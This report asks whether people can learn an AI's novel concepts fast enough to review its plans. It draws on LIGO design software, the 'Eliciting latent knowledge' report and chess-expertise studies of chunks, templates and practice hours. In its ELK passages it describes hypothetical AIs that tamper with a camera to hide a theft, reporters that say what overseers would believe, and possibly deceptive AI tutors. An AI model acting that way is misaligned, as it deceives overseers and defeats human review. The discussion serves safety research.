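# Can people learn an AI's new concepts fast enough to check its work? The evidence from research on expertise

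## Why teaching time matters for checking AI plans

AI systems write code, design experiments and propose courses of action, and people then decide whether to adopt the results. This human review is one of the main safeguards. It works as long as the reviewer can follow why a proposal should succeed, and it gets harder when the proposal depends on an idea that is new to the reviewer. One remedy is to teach the reviewer the idea, and AI safety researchers have hoped for some years that AI systems could do much of the teaching. Whether that would be quick enough depends partly on how long people take to learn something new well enough to use it, which psychologists have studied for decades in chess players, students and trainees.

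Physicists have already faced a mild version of this problem. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, or LIGO, detects ripples in space-time by bouncing laser light along two four-kilometre arms and measuring changes in length smaller than the width of a proton. Rana Adhikari, a Caltech physicist who had led the optimisation of the detector, looked for a better design using software that the physicist Mario Krenn had first written to plan optics experiments. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, nobody could make sense of the early designs. Even after the team found a way to tidy them up, Adhikari said he would have called the result ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. But the design was effective. The software had added a three-kilometre ring, between the main instrument and the detector, in which the light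 circulates. The team needed months to work out why this helped. The design probably used principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier and nobody had pursued in an experiment. Adhikari estimates the gain in sensitivity at 10 to 15%, which is a lot for an instrument that thousands of people had spent decades refining.

Adhikari's team knew as much about such detectors as almost anyone, but they still lacked the relevant idea. They spent months working it out because the software gave them a layout with no explanation. A physicist who reads the explanation now will understand the idea much sooner. The time it takes to work out an AI's idea is different from the time it takes to learn it from someone who can explain it, and the two are easy to confuse. In the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most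 extreme events*, Krenn says that the task of humans is now "to understand what the machine has done".

People can sometimes skip that task. Krenn's group also used software to redesign an experiment that entangles particles with no shared past. Krenn was at first sure the design was wrong, but a separate mathematical analysis confirmed it, and in December 2024 a team in China built the experiment and it worked. A failed bench experiment does little harm and is easy to notice. But a reviewer needs some understanding of why a plan should work if the plan could do damage before anyone can test it or fail in ways that are hard to see.

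### Reject, trust or teach

Here, a *reviewer* is a person who must judge whether an AI's plan or result is sound before anyone acts on it. A *concept* is a unit of knowledge that helps a person or a machine solve a class of problems, such as the trick behind the LIGO ring or the idea that germs cause disease. A reviewer who lacks a concept that a plan depends on can reject the plan, trust it, or learn the concept.

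Rejecting a plan means losing its benefits, which in the LIGO case would have been the 10 to 15% gain. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI safety, considers a general policy of doing without AI systems that pick incomprehensible plans. It sets the policy aside because such plans may turn out to be very effective, in which case someone will have strong reasons to build the systems and may deploy them despite the risk. A laboratory that refuses every plan its staff can't follow can't make its rivals do the same.

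When an AI's work piles up, people end up trusting it by default. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes an AI system that people developed with the help of AI agents. People made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and parameters and in 93.4% of those about goals or scope. Over four weeks, though, the median daily number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5. The researchers kept their authority, but each decision came to depend on more work than one person could inspect. *Atria Dawn* warns of a future in which reviewers can only say "yes". One project over four weeks is thin evidence of a trend, but the mechanism is easy to believe. Christiano and colleagues describe an extreme case in which people can't tell whether the factory their AIs are building will make drones to kill them. They report that nobody they had spoken to was willing to live with that.

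The remaining option is to teach the reviewer, and this report is about how long that takes. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, as a tutor. Over a long conversation, the model works out what the user knows and where the user is confused, and adapts its explanations accordingly. In their hypothetical example, a chess model notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then sets puzzles that lead in small steps to an idea no human player has. Some evidence from chess supports this hope. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found that four grandmasters improved on positions illustrating concepts from the program AlphaZero. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that models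 can now justify their actions in English. A design program that could do so might have saved Adhikari's team some of those months.

One worry is that the tutor may be the system under review. Kim and colleagues concede that their method is a poor fit for high-stakes cases with potentially deceptive models, and they recommend techniques that examine a model's internals directly for those cases. They do think a long, probing conversation would make a lie hard to keep up, especially if researchers were altering the model's internals at the same time. But the tutor's honesty is a separate problem from how fast the pupil learns, since a person would still need time to learn from an honest tutor.

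### What a learner has to store

Psychologists distinguish *working memory*, which holds the few things a person is attending to, from *long-term memory*, the large store of what the person has learned. A new explanation has to pass through working memory a few items at a time, and what counts as one item depends on what the person has already learned.

A child who has only just learned the alphabet sees the words BREAKFAST TABLE as fourteen letters and may well forget the first ones before reaching the last. A fluent reader sees two words and has attention left over for the rest of the sentence. The fluent reader need not have a bigger working memory, because years of reading have turned each word into a *chunk*, a familiar group of elements that a person has stored in long-term memory and recognises as one unit. An expert's *pattern library* is all the chunks, and larger patterns containing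 them, that the expert has stored for a field. Fluent readers have one for written English, and radiologists have one for X-ray images. Much of the evidence for this account comes from experiments on the memory of chess players.

The same thing happens when a reviewer reads an AI's explanation. A correct and complete explanation can still fail if it uses ten terms that the reviewer has to stop and unpack. A colleague who already has those chunks can read it easily. *Teaching time*, the hours a learner needs before passing a test on new examples of a concept, therefore depends on both the concept and the learner. The test uses new examples because people often feel that they understand an explanation when they can only repeat it, and a reviewer in that state won't notice a case in which it doesn't hold.

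### The report on latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu carefully describe the hope of teaching reviewers and give one reason to doubt it. In their toy example, an AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The AI's predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search procedure picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some of those would keep the diamond on screen by tampering with the camera. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not forecast the picture. Christiano and colleagues want to train another component, the reporter, to answer plain questions from the information in the predictor, such as whether the diamond is still there.

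The difficulty starts because people have to supply the training answers. One possible reporter accurately translates what the predictor has worked out. Another gives whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. Both score equally well on every case that people judge correctly, and their answers differ only on the cases that people would get wrong.

Missing concepts produce such cases. In one of the report's examples, an attack on the vault begins by repeatedly accessing a single location in computer memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera feed. A person can notice the repeated accesses but, not knowing what they do, puts the chance of tampering at 1%, while the predictor's estimate is 49%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a reviewer who lacks one concept can see the evidence of an attack without recognising it.

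Christiano and colleagues consider a strategy they call "have AI help humans improve our understanding". They treat a person's understanding of the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and use "doing science" to mean everything that ordinarily changes it, from reading a book or going to school to running an experiment. They see no reason to think traditional science could keep up with AI systems that learn extremely quickly, but AI assistants might speed it up and widen it enough for human understanding to keep pace. Most proposals for making such assistants safe break a task into smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge the smallest directly. All of these proposals could fail, but their report assumes for the sake of argument that they succeed and that the assistants describe their findings honestly.

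On that assumption the strategy helps, because a person with better understanding can operate the vault using ideas an untaught person would never have had, and can then label the results correctly. A reporter that merely imitates untaught people gets those labels wrong, so training penalizes it.

The report then looks for a way this could fail. It tests ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a world where the strategy fails. One plausible world is enough to reject the strategy. Here the breaker suggests that gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters a little at a time to reduce their errors, may be more efficient than science. Nothing guarantees that the two learn the same things for the same effort. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts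 the shapes of proteins, with a model that could break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The explaining model might well take far more resources to train. In that case, people and their assistants on a fixed budget would end up with the best picture of the world that humans can understand within that budget. An AI could still tamper with the camera using a fact missing from that picture, and the reporter would not mention it.

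Effort here means computation. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the unsafe AI, because one that needed much more would lose out commercially. The counterexample is that good explanations may need more computation than that. They say this looks plausible, at least superficially, but leave room for a builder to argue that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

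The report hardly considers an individual's time. It comes up in a footnote to the next strategy, imitative generalization, which would let an efficient search find the change to a person's Bayes net that most improves that person's predictions. The footnote says the person would need AI assistants, particularly because a proposed change "may be too large for a human to process" in a reasonable amount of time. The main text mentions time elsewhere, but as something humanity spends collectively. It suggests that if aliens gave us the code of a simulation we were living in, we might see how it matched the familiar world in "a mere few years", while discovering the rules unaided could have taken tens of thousands. The omission makes sense because the report looks for a procedure that people could run in principle, and it says there will probably be no time to run one of the procedures it has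 in mind.

Learning time matters because cheap computing would not remove it. Even if computing were free and an honest assistant could perfectly explain everything the predictor had learned, someone would still have to study it all at human speed, and the explanations would arrive faster than ever. An idea can also be hard to extract but quick to teach, as the LIGO ring seems to have been.

The same report contains a good objection to this worry. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to give honest answers to questions that already mean something to the person asking, not to explain new concepts. If an AI knows that viruses cause flu and its overseers believe in miasma, or bad air, the AI need not teach them about viruses. It only has to avoid unambiguous falsehoods about the things they can already ask about. If that worked reliably, reviewers could guard against the worst outcomes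 with the concepts they have. But in 2021 Christiano and colleagues had no method that they thought would work in the worst case, and Christiano put the chance that one is possible at perhaps 50%. Even success would mostly postpone the learning. They concede that judging the long-run consequences of an AI's actions may take concepts that people don't have yet, and they leave those judgements to wiser future versions of ourselves, whom the AI is to keep safe in the meantime. Those future people would still have to learn the concepts, though with less hurry.

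### One concept or a whole library

How long teaching takes depends heavily on how much the learner is missing. Adhikari's team already knew interferometers, lasers and quantum noise and lacked only one idea, so they could use it as soon as they learned it. A government official with no physics who had to approve the same design could learn the sentence "a ring recirculates the light" in a few seconds, but would be no better able to judge whether the ring is a good plan. That takes the pattern library that the physicists spent their careers building. Teaching an expert one new concept is different from building a whole library in a new field, so evidence about one can't stand in for evidence about the other. Grandmasters who learn an idea from AlphaZero already have a full library, so their results are evidence about teaching experts.

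Expert reviewers may need only the faster kind of teaching if a plan stays within one field and adds to what they already know. But a plan that draws on five fields makes every reviewer a novice in most of it. Five specialists could each check the part in their own field, though that may leave nobody who understands why the whole plan is supposed to work.

The AI's concepts may also not build on human ones. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch and raise it as a counterexample to imitative generalization, because the model that predicts best may not use familiar categories such as "diamond" and "robber". They imagine an AI that makes long-range forecasts from alien principles about memes and sociology, without ever referring to what individual people believe or want. A political scientist reviewing its plans would have to learn a new subject. Christiano and colleagues think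 such a clean break is unlikely in basic physics, and they worry most about messy mismatches that people lack the language to describe. The evidence from chess suggests a smaller gap. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond existing human knowledge but is "not beyond human grasp", though chess has fixed rules and people had studied it for centuries before AlphaZero.

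## What chess players remember after five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how strong and weaker chess players choose a move. In work published in Dutch in 1946 and in English in 1965, he found that masters did not look further ahead or consider more moves, and may have considered fewer. But they mostly considered good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones.

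In a memory test, de Groot showed chess players a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then removed it and asked them to rebuild it on another board. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that a grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after looking for two to five seconds. The weakest player, a strong club player, got barely 50%.

Chess masters might remember positions better than weaker players because they have unusually good memories or because they know a lot about chess. Placing the pieces at random separates the two explanations, because there are just as many pieces to remember but few familiar arrangements. On random boards, masters did no better than weaker players. But nobody had published these results in detail or found an objective way to tell which groups of pieces a master was seeing.

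### Three players and 28 positions

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tried to fill both gaps. They tested a master, a class A player (a strong club player, two grades below master) and a beginner. They took ten middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces and ten endgame positions with 12 to 15 from published games. They made eight more by shuffling the pieces of real positions.

In the recall task, the player sat in front of an empty board, with the position on a second board behind a partition. The experimenters removed the partition for five seconds, and the player then placed as many pieces as he could remember. He could take as long as he liked but rarely needed more than a minute. If he made a mistake on a real position, the experimenters cleared his board and gave him another five-second look, repeating this until he had it right.

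After one look at a real middle game, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player about eight and the beginner about four. In the endgames the figures were about eight, seven and four. On the random boards skill made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage came almost entirely from the first look. On each later look he added about four pieces while the others added five or six, though they had more left to add.

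De Groot's masters had placed 23 or 24 pieces out of 25, so 16 was a rather poor score. Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions was to blame. Some came from games between weaker players, and several from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of such positions. On nine calmer positions from master games, his score rose from 62% to 81%, and the other two players improved by about 15 percentage points each. Even a master seems to remember less when a real position looks unreasonable to him.

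Within a second, the master recognised four of the nine new positions as ones he had seen before. He got 83% of the pieces right in those four and 79% in the other five, so recognising a position hardly helped. Remembering particular games therefore can't account for his advantage. He must have been using something that many games have in common.

### Finding where a chunk ends

Chase and Simon thought the master remembered groups of pieces, each stored in memory as a chunk. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they gave players a second task, copying a position that stayed in view. Players could look at the original as often as they wished, and Chase and Simon assumed they would pick up one chunk per glance. They filmed the players and timed the gap between placing one piece and the next.

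When a player placed two pieces without looking back, the pause between placements was seldom longer than two seconds. When he looked back in between, it averaged 2.8 seconds for the master and 3.5 for the beginner. In the recall task there was nothing to look back at, but the pauses had a similar pattern, with many short ones and a tail of long ones. So Chase and Simon proposed that a pause of more than two seconds meant the player was fetching a new chunk.

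They could test this because pieces in the same chunk should be related. For every pair of pieces placed consecutively, they recorded whether one attacked the other, whether one defended the other, whether the two stood on adjacent squares, and whether the two shared a colour or a type. They then compared the results with the proportions expected if players had placed the pieces in random order.

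Two adjacent pieces of the same colour and type, one defending the other, are nearly always two pawns in a chain. Such pairs are 1.6% of all the possible pairs in the positions. In the copy task, they made up 23% of pairs placed within one glance and about 1% of pairs with a glance between them. In the recall task, they made up 18% of pairs placed with a short pause between them and under 3% of pairs with a long one. The boundaries between groups of pieces fell in similar places in both tasks. Over all the combinations of relations, the within-glance pairs in the copy task closely resembled the short-pause pairs in the recall task (a correlation of 0.89), while pairs separated by a glance or a long pause looked much like random ones.

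All three players showed nearly the same pattern of relations, grouping pieces by colour, closeness and defence, but the beginner's groups were smaller. In the middle games, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Chase and Simon identified 77 of the master's chunks in 14 positions. Of these, 47 included a chain of pawns, and over three quarters belonged to one of three familiar types.

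Their explanation is that the master has the same small working memory as anyone else, but fills it with labels for patterns in long-term memory. If he can hold about five labels and each stands for four or five pieces, he can rebuild a board of more than 20. A random board contains few patterns he has stored, so he has to remember it piece by piece, like a beginner.

On this account, everyone should recall about the same number of chunks, and the master's should be larger. But the master recalled 7.7 chunks per middle game and the beginner 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures that their method couldn't detect, or might fill in some pieces by informed guesswork. Guesswork is quite plausible, since de Groot had worked out that a player could get more than 44% of a position right just by setting up an average master position.

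### Larger chunks, and fewer of them

The earlier study had only three players, and its master was in his forties and out of practice. Players also picked up several pieces at once, so the number they could hold may have limited the size of a chunk. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, therefore repeated both tasks on a computer with 26 tournament and club players, who had to select and place each piece separately with a mouse. The results supported the two-second boundary. After subtracting mouse time, they found that about 80% of the gaps between pieces placed after the same glance were under two seconds, compared with about 1% of the gaps between pieces placed after different glances.

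Masters' chunks were much larger than in 1973, but either the different players or the different equipment could have been the cause. Gobet and Clarkson settled this in *Chunks in expert memory* by testing the same 12 people on both a physical board and a computer. The players recalled equally well on both. When masters recalled real positions, their largest chunk averaged 14.8 pieces on the computer and 7.5 on the physical board, as one would expect if players using wooden pieces have to pause to pick up another handful.

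Players needed fewer chunks when the chunks were larger. On the computer, players at every level recalled fewer than three chunks per position. On the physical board, they recalled about two or fewer for random positions, but masters recalled 4.5 and class B players 4.8 for positions from real games. Gobet and Clarkson attribute those exceptions to large chunks being broken up. They conclude that Chase and Simon overestimated the capacity of working memory and underestimated how much an expert can store in one chunk.

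The count depends somewhat on the method. Gobet and Clarkson left out pieces that players placed singly because most of these seemed to be guesses, but any single piece that a player did remember would also take up room. A separate check, in which players circled the groups of pieces that belonged together, failed. The circled groups averaged about four pieces in real positions and did not grow with skill, although earlier studies had found that circled groups matched chunks well. The players did this last, after a long session, and many had lost interest. The evidence that working memory holds very few chunks is good, but an exact figure of two or three is less secure.

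Players' scores differed between the two studies, but in both of them recall of real positions rose steeply with skill, while recall of random ones rose only a little:

| Players | Real positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gobet and Simon: masters | 92% | 19% |
| Experts (one grade below master) | 57% | 14% |
| Class A | 32% | 12% |
| Gobet and Clarkson: masters | 70% | 22% |
| Class B | 45% | 17% |
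| Novices | 17% | 14% |

### The small advantage on random boards

In both studies the stronger players did slightly better on random boards, although neither difference was statistically significant. Gobet describes a review he and Simon did of about a dozen experiments, which found that skill helps slightly on random boards, contrary to the 1973 finding of no difference that textbooks have long repeated. After a look of ten seconds or less, masters place an average of 5.5 pieces from a random position and the weakest players place 2.6. Single experiments usually fail to detect the difference because they test few people and the effect is small.

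The chunk account predicts this result. If someone scatters 25 pieces over a board, a few will land in familiar arrangements by chance, and a player who has stored more patterns is more likely to recognize one. The correction also shows that this helps only a little. Masters who studied a random board for a minute still got only about 17 of 26 pieces right, fewer than they get after two seconds with a real position.

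### Templates and the rival theories

A harder problem for the 1973 account is that masters still remember positions after being distracted. If the labels for a position are held in working memory, a demanding task between seeing the position and recalling it ought to displace them. The psychologist Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before recalling a position, and gave some of them another task during the wait. Their scores fell by only 6 to 8%, and even finding the best move in a different position did not significantly harm recall. In other experiments, players saw up to five boards in succession for five seconds each, and the total number of pieces they recalled rose with the number of boards. In *Skill and Working Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1982) counted the master's extra chunks as part of the same problem. Experts must be storing some of what they see in long-term memory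 within seconds, although in the original theory storing a new chunk takes about eight seconds.

Gobet and Simon's template theory proposes that chunks a player meets very often grow into templates, which are large stored patterns with fixed parts and open slots. A template for the middle game that usually follows a certain opening might fix the positions of the pawns and the castled king and leave a slot for the square of a particular knight. Building a template is slow, but filling a slot takes about a second. The template also has links to the plans and moves that suit that kind of position. A master who sees five boards needs to remember only one template for each. The theory assumes that working memory holds three items, which equals or slightly exceeds the estimate from the computer experiments.

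Slots let one pattern cover many positions. Very large chunks without slots would be a simpler explanation of masters' recall, but a player would need an enormous stock of them to recognise new positions, because an exact arrangement of 15 pieces hardly ever recurs.

Dennis Holding, a psychologist who rejected chunks altogether, proposed a theory called SEEK, for search, evaluation and knowledge. On his view masters play better because they search more and better, judge the resulting positions better and know more. They remember a position as a variation on a general type, largely in words, and their knowledge doesn't depend on exactly where the pieces stand. Several findings count against this:

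- Shifting familiar groups of pieces to another part of the board sharply reduces recall of them, and even a mirror image of a position is slightly harder to recall.
- Occupying players with a visual task while they look at a position cuts their recall by more than two thirds, while a verbal task hardly affects it.
- Charness tested one player twice, nine years apart, during which the player improved from an ordinary club player to master strength. His chunks were larger the second time, but he searched no further.

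Another theory grew out of memory training. Chase and Ericsson read random digits to a volunteer, one per second, and asked him to repeat them in order. His span rose from a normal seven digits to 82 after two years and 264 sessions. A second person using his system reached 68. Both tied the digits to things they already knew and kept the order in what Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure, a framework in long-term memory that the person builds in advance and fills as the digits arrive. Their working memory had not grown. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch later extended the idea to experts in general, calling it long-term working memory. For chess, they suggested a mental board of 64 squares on which the expert can quickly store each piece.

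Random positions are the best test of that suggestion. A mental board should hold any arrangement of pieces, so masters should recall random positions very well, but they do badly. They should also recall an endgame of a dozen pieces perfectly, but the 1973 master managed about eight. Gobet points out that storing a full board in five seconds would require storing a piece every 160 milliseconds, while the trained memory experts needed at least a second per item. The theory fits these results better if experts store whole patterns on the mental board, but the patterns then explain most of the recall, and the theory differs little from template theory. The best direct evidence for the theory is one player who could follow a game without seeing the board and name the piece on any square in about two seconds, but nobody tested him on random positions.

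Gobet, who wrote the comparison of these theories, helped to invent the one he judges best. He also concedes that the others are often stated too vaguely to test, which makes some of the case against them less conclusive. The disagreement matters less for teaching people, because template theory and the pattern version of long-term working memory both say that experts take in a lot at once by using knowledge they built up beforehand. Even Holding agreed that becoming a master takes a great deal of time and effort.

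### What this means for a reviewer

Chase and Ericsson describe studies that found the same effect in bridge players, electronics technicians and programmers, among others. Bridge experts can remember a hand sorted by suit almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds, but they do as badly as everyone else on an unsorted hand. In one study, the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real program but six of a scrambled one, where experience made almost no difference. A senior engineer reading AI-written code relies on the same kind of knowledge, and has less of an advantage over a junior one when the code doesn't follow familiar patterns.

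What people remember can depend on which concepts they apply. One experiment taught people both go and gomoku, which use the same board and stones but have different aims. It then showed them the same arrangement of stones twice, rotated and with the colours swapped so that nobody noticed. People who thought the position was from go remembered nearly twice as many of the stones that matter in go as of those that matter in gomoku. When they thought it was from gomoku, the result reversed. So a reviewer may read an AI's plan carefully and still not remember the parts that matter, because they lack the concept that would make those parts stand out.

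But a random board is an extreme case because it has no structure to learn. A plan built on a new concept does have structure, though the reviewer hasn't learned it yet, and most such plans will also contain plenty that is familiar. How much the reviewer's expertise helps probably depends on how much of the material matches what they have stored in memory, just as skilled chess players lose a little of their recall advantage when a position is mirrored and nearly all of it when the pieces are shuffled.

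A reviewer can keep a plan on the desk and reread it, so the copy task is a closer comparison than recall after five seconds. In Gobet and Simon's version, masters spent about 29 seconds studying a real position in order to copy it, and class A players about 77. On random boards the masters needed 97 seconds. Keeping the material in view gets around the limit on memory, but it takes more time and doesn't guarantee understanding. Class A players and experts copied 38% of the random boards strictly row by row or column by column, which can get every piece right without any understanding of the position. A reviewer can likewise check a plan line by line without understanding it.

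Expertise may also help with unfamiliar material in ways that a memory test doesn't measure. Holding and Robert Reynolds gave players random positions and asked them to find the best move. Stronger players recalled the positions no better than weaker ones, but they found better moves. Gobet and Simon reply that familiar patterns can reappear as a player imagines the moves ahead. That may well be right, but the experts still had an advantage on strange positions once they had time to think. A physicist reviewing an odd detector design probably has a similar advantage over someone with no training in physics.

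Players recall a position better if they hear a general description of it, such as the type of opening, before they see it rather than afterwards. Template theory explains this: the description calls up a template, and the player can then use the few seconds of viewing to fill its slots. So a reviewer should be taught the concept before reading the plan that uses it. But the description helps because the player already has the template, and someone meeting a concept for the first time has to build one.

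## How many patterns a master stores, and the hours it takes

Psychologists have estimated how many patterns a chess master has stored and how long a person takes to store one. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how fast a perfect teacher could teach them all: about 111 hours, or less than three working weeks. Real players need roughly a hundred times as long, and the reasons for the difference matter for judging how much of the work an AI teacher could take over.

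### From a computer program to 50,000 patterns

Researchers can't directly count the patterns in a master's memory, so Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated the number by writing a program that did the recall task and working backwards from its scores. The program, MAPP, stored its patterns in a discrimination net, a structure taken from an earlier model of human memory called EPAM. The net puts each group of pieces through a series of tests on its features, such as which piece stands on a certain square. Each result sends the group down a different branch until it reaches a stored pattern or a dead end. Adding a branch stores a new pattern.

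The Chess Programming Wiki describes how MAPP memorized and rebuilt a chess position. The program started from one prominent piece and ran the cluster of pieces around it through the net. If the cluster matched a stored pattern, MAPP put a symbol for that pattern in a short-term store, which held no more than seven symbols, and moved on to another prominent piece. It stopped when it ran out of prominent pieces or the store was full. Then it looked up each symbol in the net and put the pieces back on the board. Because the short-term store was small and fixed, the score depended heavily on which patterns the net contained.

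Gobet reports that MAPP recalled more than class A players and less than masters, and that it placed the same groups of pieces as people did. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from these results and estimated that 10,000 to 100,000 patterns would explain a grandmaster's recall. Later writers usually quote 50,000. Simon and Chase pointed out that a competent speaker of English knows a similar number of words.

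The range is wide partly because recall rises slowly as the number of stored patterns grows. In a later simulation, a program's recall rose with the logarithm of that number, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A small error in a grandmaster's recall score therefore leads to a large error in the estimated number of patterns needed to match it, so the figure of 50,000 is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

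### Holding's objection

Holding, who proposed the SEEK theory, considered the estimate of 50,000 patterns far too high. He suggested that ignoring colour would halve the total and that ignoring location would cut it further. For example, White and Black can each castle on either side of the board, and the king often ends up behind three pawns. A program that stores exact squares and colours needs four patterns for this, whereas a person who remembers "king behind three pawns" needs only one.

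Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, replied that the same group of pieces functions differently on different squares. In their example, a white bishop defended by a pawn, with nothing else on the board, controls nine squares near the middle but only one when the pair is shifted towards the edge. A player who stored only "pawn defends bishop" would miss most of what matters about the arrangement.

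Gobet and Simon used mirror images to test whether players store the exact squares of pieces or only the relations between them. Reflecting a position keeps every attack and defence between the pieces, so a player who stores only relations should recall the reflection as easily as the original, while one who stores exact squares should find it harder. They first tested a simplified version of CHREST, a program from the same family as MAPP that stores each pattern together with its location. CHREST learned from several thousand positions in recent grandmaster games until its net had 70,000 entries, and they tested it on 50 new positions as it learned. Each position appeared in its original form, with White's and Black's arrangements exchanged, with left and right swapped, and with both changes.

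Exchanging the sides barely affected CHREST, whose average recall fell from 65.4% to 63.2%. Swapping left and right cut it to 53.3%, and doing both cut it to 52.5%. Gobet and Simon then gave the same kinds of position to 25 players for five seconds each. None of the players seemed to notice what had happened to the boards, but their scores followed the program's:

| | Original or sides exchanged | Left and right swapped |
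|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3% | 62.9% |
| Experts | 49.7% | 38.6% |
| Class A players | 34.5% | 27.5% |
| CHREST | 64.3% | 52.9% |

The average drop was 10.3 percentage points for the players and 11.4 for the program. An earlier experiment by the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma supported the same conclusion. Players recall groups of pieces badly when the groups are shifted across the board, but this might only be because they avoid the parts that look odd. To test this, Saariluoma built boards from quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its proper place. Players recalled these boards about as well as real positions. So familiar parts are enough for good recall, and a reviewer might well remember every part of an AI's plan without noticing that the parts don't fit together.

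Gobet and Simon concluded that players store both colour and location, and that 50,000 is not excessive. Their case is good on location but weaker on colour, because exchanging the sides made no reliable difference to the players. It also made little difference to CHREST, which did store colours, so the result is little help in deciding whether players store them too. Holding's halving of the estimate may therefore still be right. Gobet and Simon also allow that players may store both specific patterns and more general ones. The mirror-image results removed one reason for lowering the estimate, but they did not provide an independent count of a master's patterns.

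In the later paper *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon show a template that the program CHREST learned when its net held 300,000 chunks, three times the top of the 1973 range. That is the size of a program's memory, not a measurement of a person's. But they also call 50,000 a first estimate, and the true number could be several times higher.

### Eight seconds a pattern

EPAM and its descendants assume that a person takes about eight seconds to learn a new chunk. That assumption had worked in simulations of verbal learning, and Gobet and Simon tested whether it also worked for chess. They showed positions to 20 players, from class A to master, for one second to a minute and asked them to recall each one. With real positions, masters recalled about as much after one second as experts (the grade below) did after ten, and masters improved very little after three seconds.

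Those results mostly measure recognition and provide little evidence of how fast masters learn. Random boards are a better test. The model predicts that strong players will pull further ahead on them as viewing time increases, because they can join small groups into larger ones while weaker players are still joining single pieces. The strong players did pull further ahead, and CHREST matched the players' scores closely. The eight-second figure therefore has some support in chess, but only for what people can reproduce straight after looking, since the experiment did not test what they remembered a month later.

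At eight seconds each, the various estimates of a master's library would take this long to learn:

| Patterns | Hours |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22 |
| 50,000 | 111 |
| 100,000 | 222 |
| 300,000 | 667 |

Even the last figure is less than half of a working year.

### What players report

Simon and Chase (1973), in *Skill in Chess*, made the best-known estimate of how long it takes to become a chess master. They knew of nobody, not even Bobby Fischer, who had become a grandmaster without about ten years of intense work on the game. In a passage that Skepticality reprints, they put a master's total "very roughly" at 10,000 to 50,000 hours. They put a class A player's total at 1,000 to 5,000 hours.

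Several players have since become grandmasters in less than ten years. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, mention Ruslan Ponomariov and Peter Leko, who both said they learned to play at seven and who both became grandmasters at 14. Magnus Carlsen hardly played until he was eight and became a grandmaster at 13, in about half the supposed minimum time. These players may have cut the years more than the hours of practice, though, since a child who practises five hours a day for five years puts in more than 9,000 hours.

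Gobet and Campitelli tried to count hours directly. They gave a questionnaire to 104 players, from weak amateurs to three grandmasters, at clubs and tournaments in Buenos Aires. For each year, the players wrote down how many hours a week they had studied chess alone and how many they had spent playing or studying with other people. Gobet and Campitelli multiplied the weekly figures by 52 and added up the years. They could also find out from old rating lists when 34 of the players had reached 2200 points, the threshold for a master.

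On average, those 34 had put in 11,053 hours by then. The quickest had needed 3,016 and the slowest 23,608.

People may not remember accurately how much they practised as teenagers, and multiplying weekly hours by 52 assumes that they practised every week. Campitelli and Gobet, in *The Role of Practice in Chess*, defend the method because such reports have agreed fairly well with independent measures, and surveys on three continents have found broadly similar links between practice and skill. A more serious problem for planning teaching is that the average covers only people who became masters. Some of the players who never became masters reported more than 25,000 hours.

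Dividing 11,053 hours by 50,000 patterns gives about 13 minutes a pattern, compared with the model's eight seconds. Even the quickest player took 27 times as long as the model predicts.

### Where the other hours go

The 111 hours would at best produce someone who can remember chess positions. MAPP and the simplified CHREST stored where the pieces stood and never had to choose a move. In Chase and Simon's theory, a pattern helps a player because it brings a plausible move to mind. The player imagines the resulting position, recognises new patterns in it, and so gets ideas for the next move. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, cite another of Saariluoma's experiments as evidence that patterns and moves are linked in memory. Players looking for checkmate tended to choose a long but familiar route even when a shorter, unusual one was available.

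Holding doubted that patterns could do this, because most of the ones Chase and Simon found were pawn chains, which don't suggest many moves. Gobet and Simon answer that pawn structures show players where the other pieces belong, such as a knight in front of an isolated pawn. They are surely right, since chess authors have written whole books on pawn structures. But this also means that, beyond each pattern's shape, a player has to learn what the pattern is good for, which moves go with it and when those moves are bad.

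Learning templates may take up much of the time. Gobet and Simon think that each one may take hours to learn, and that masters have several thousand, including some for positions they seldom meet in their own games. Three thousand templates at three hours each would take 9,000 hours, close to the Argentine average. This match is weak evidence because the hours per template are a guess, but the calculation suggests that the hundredfold gap need not mean that players waste 99% of their practice.

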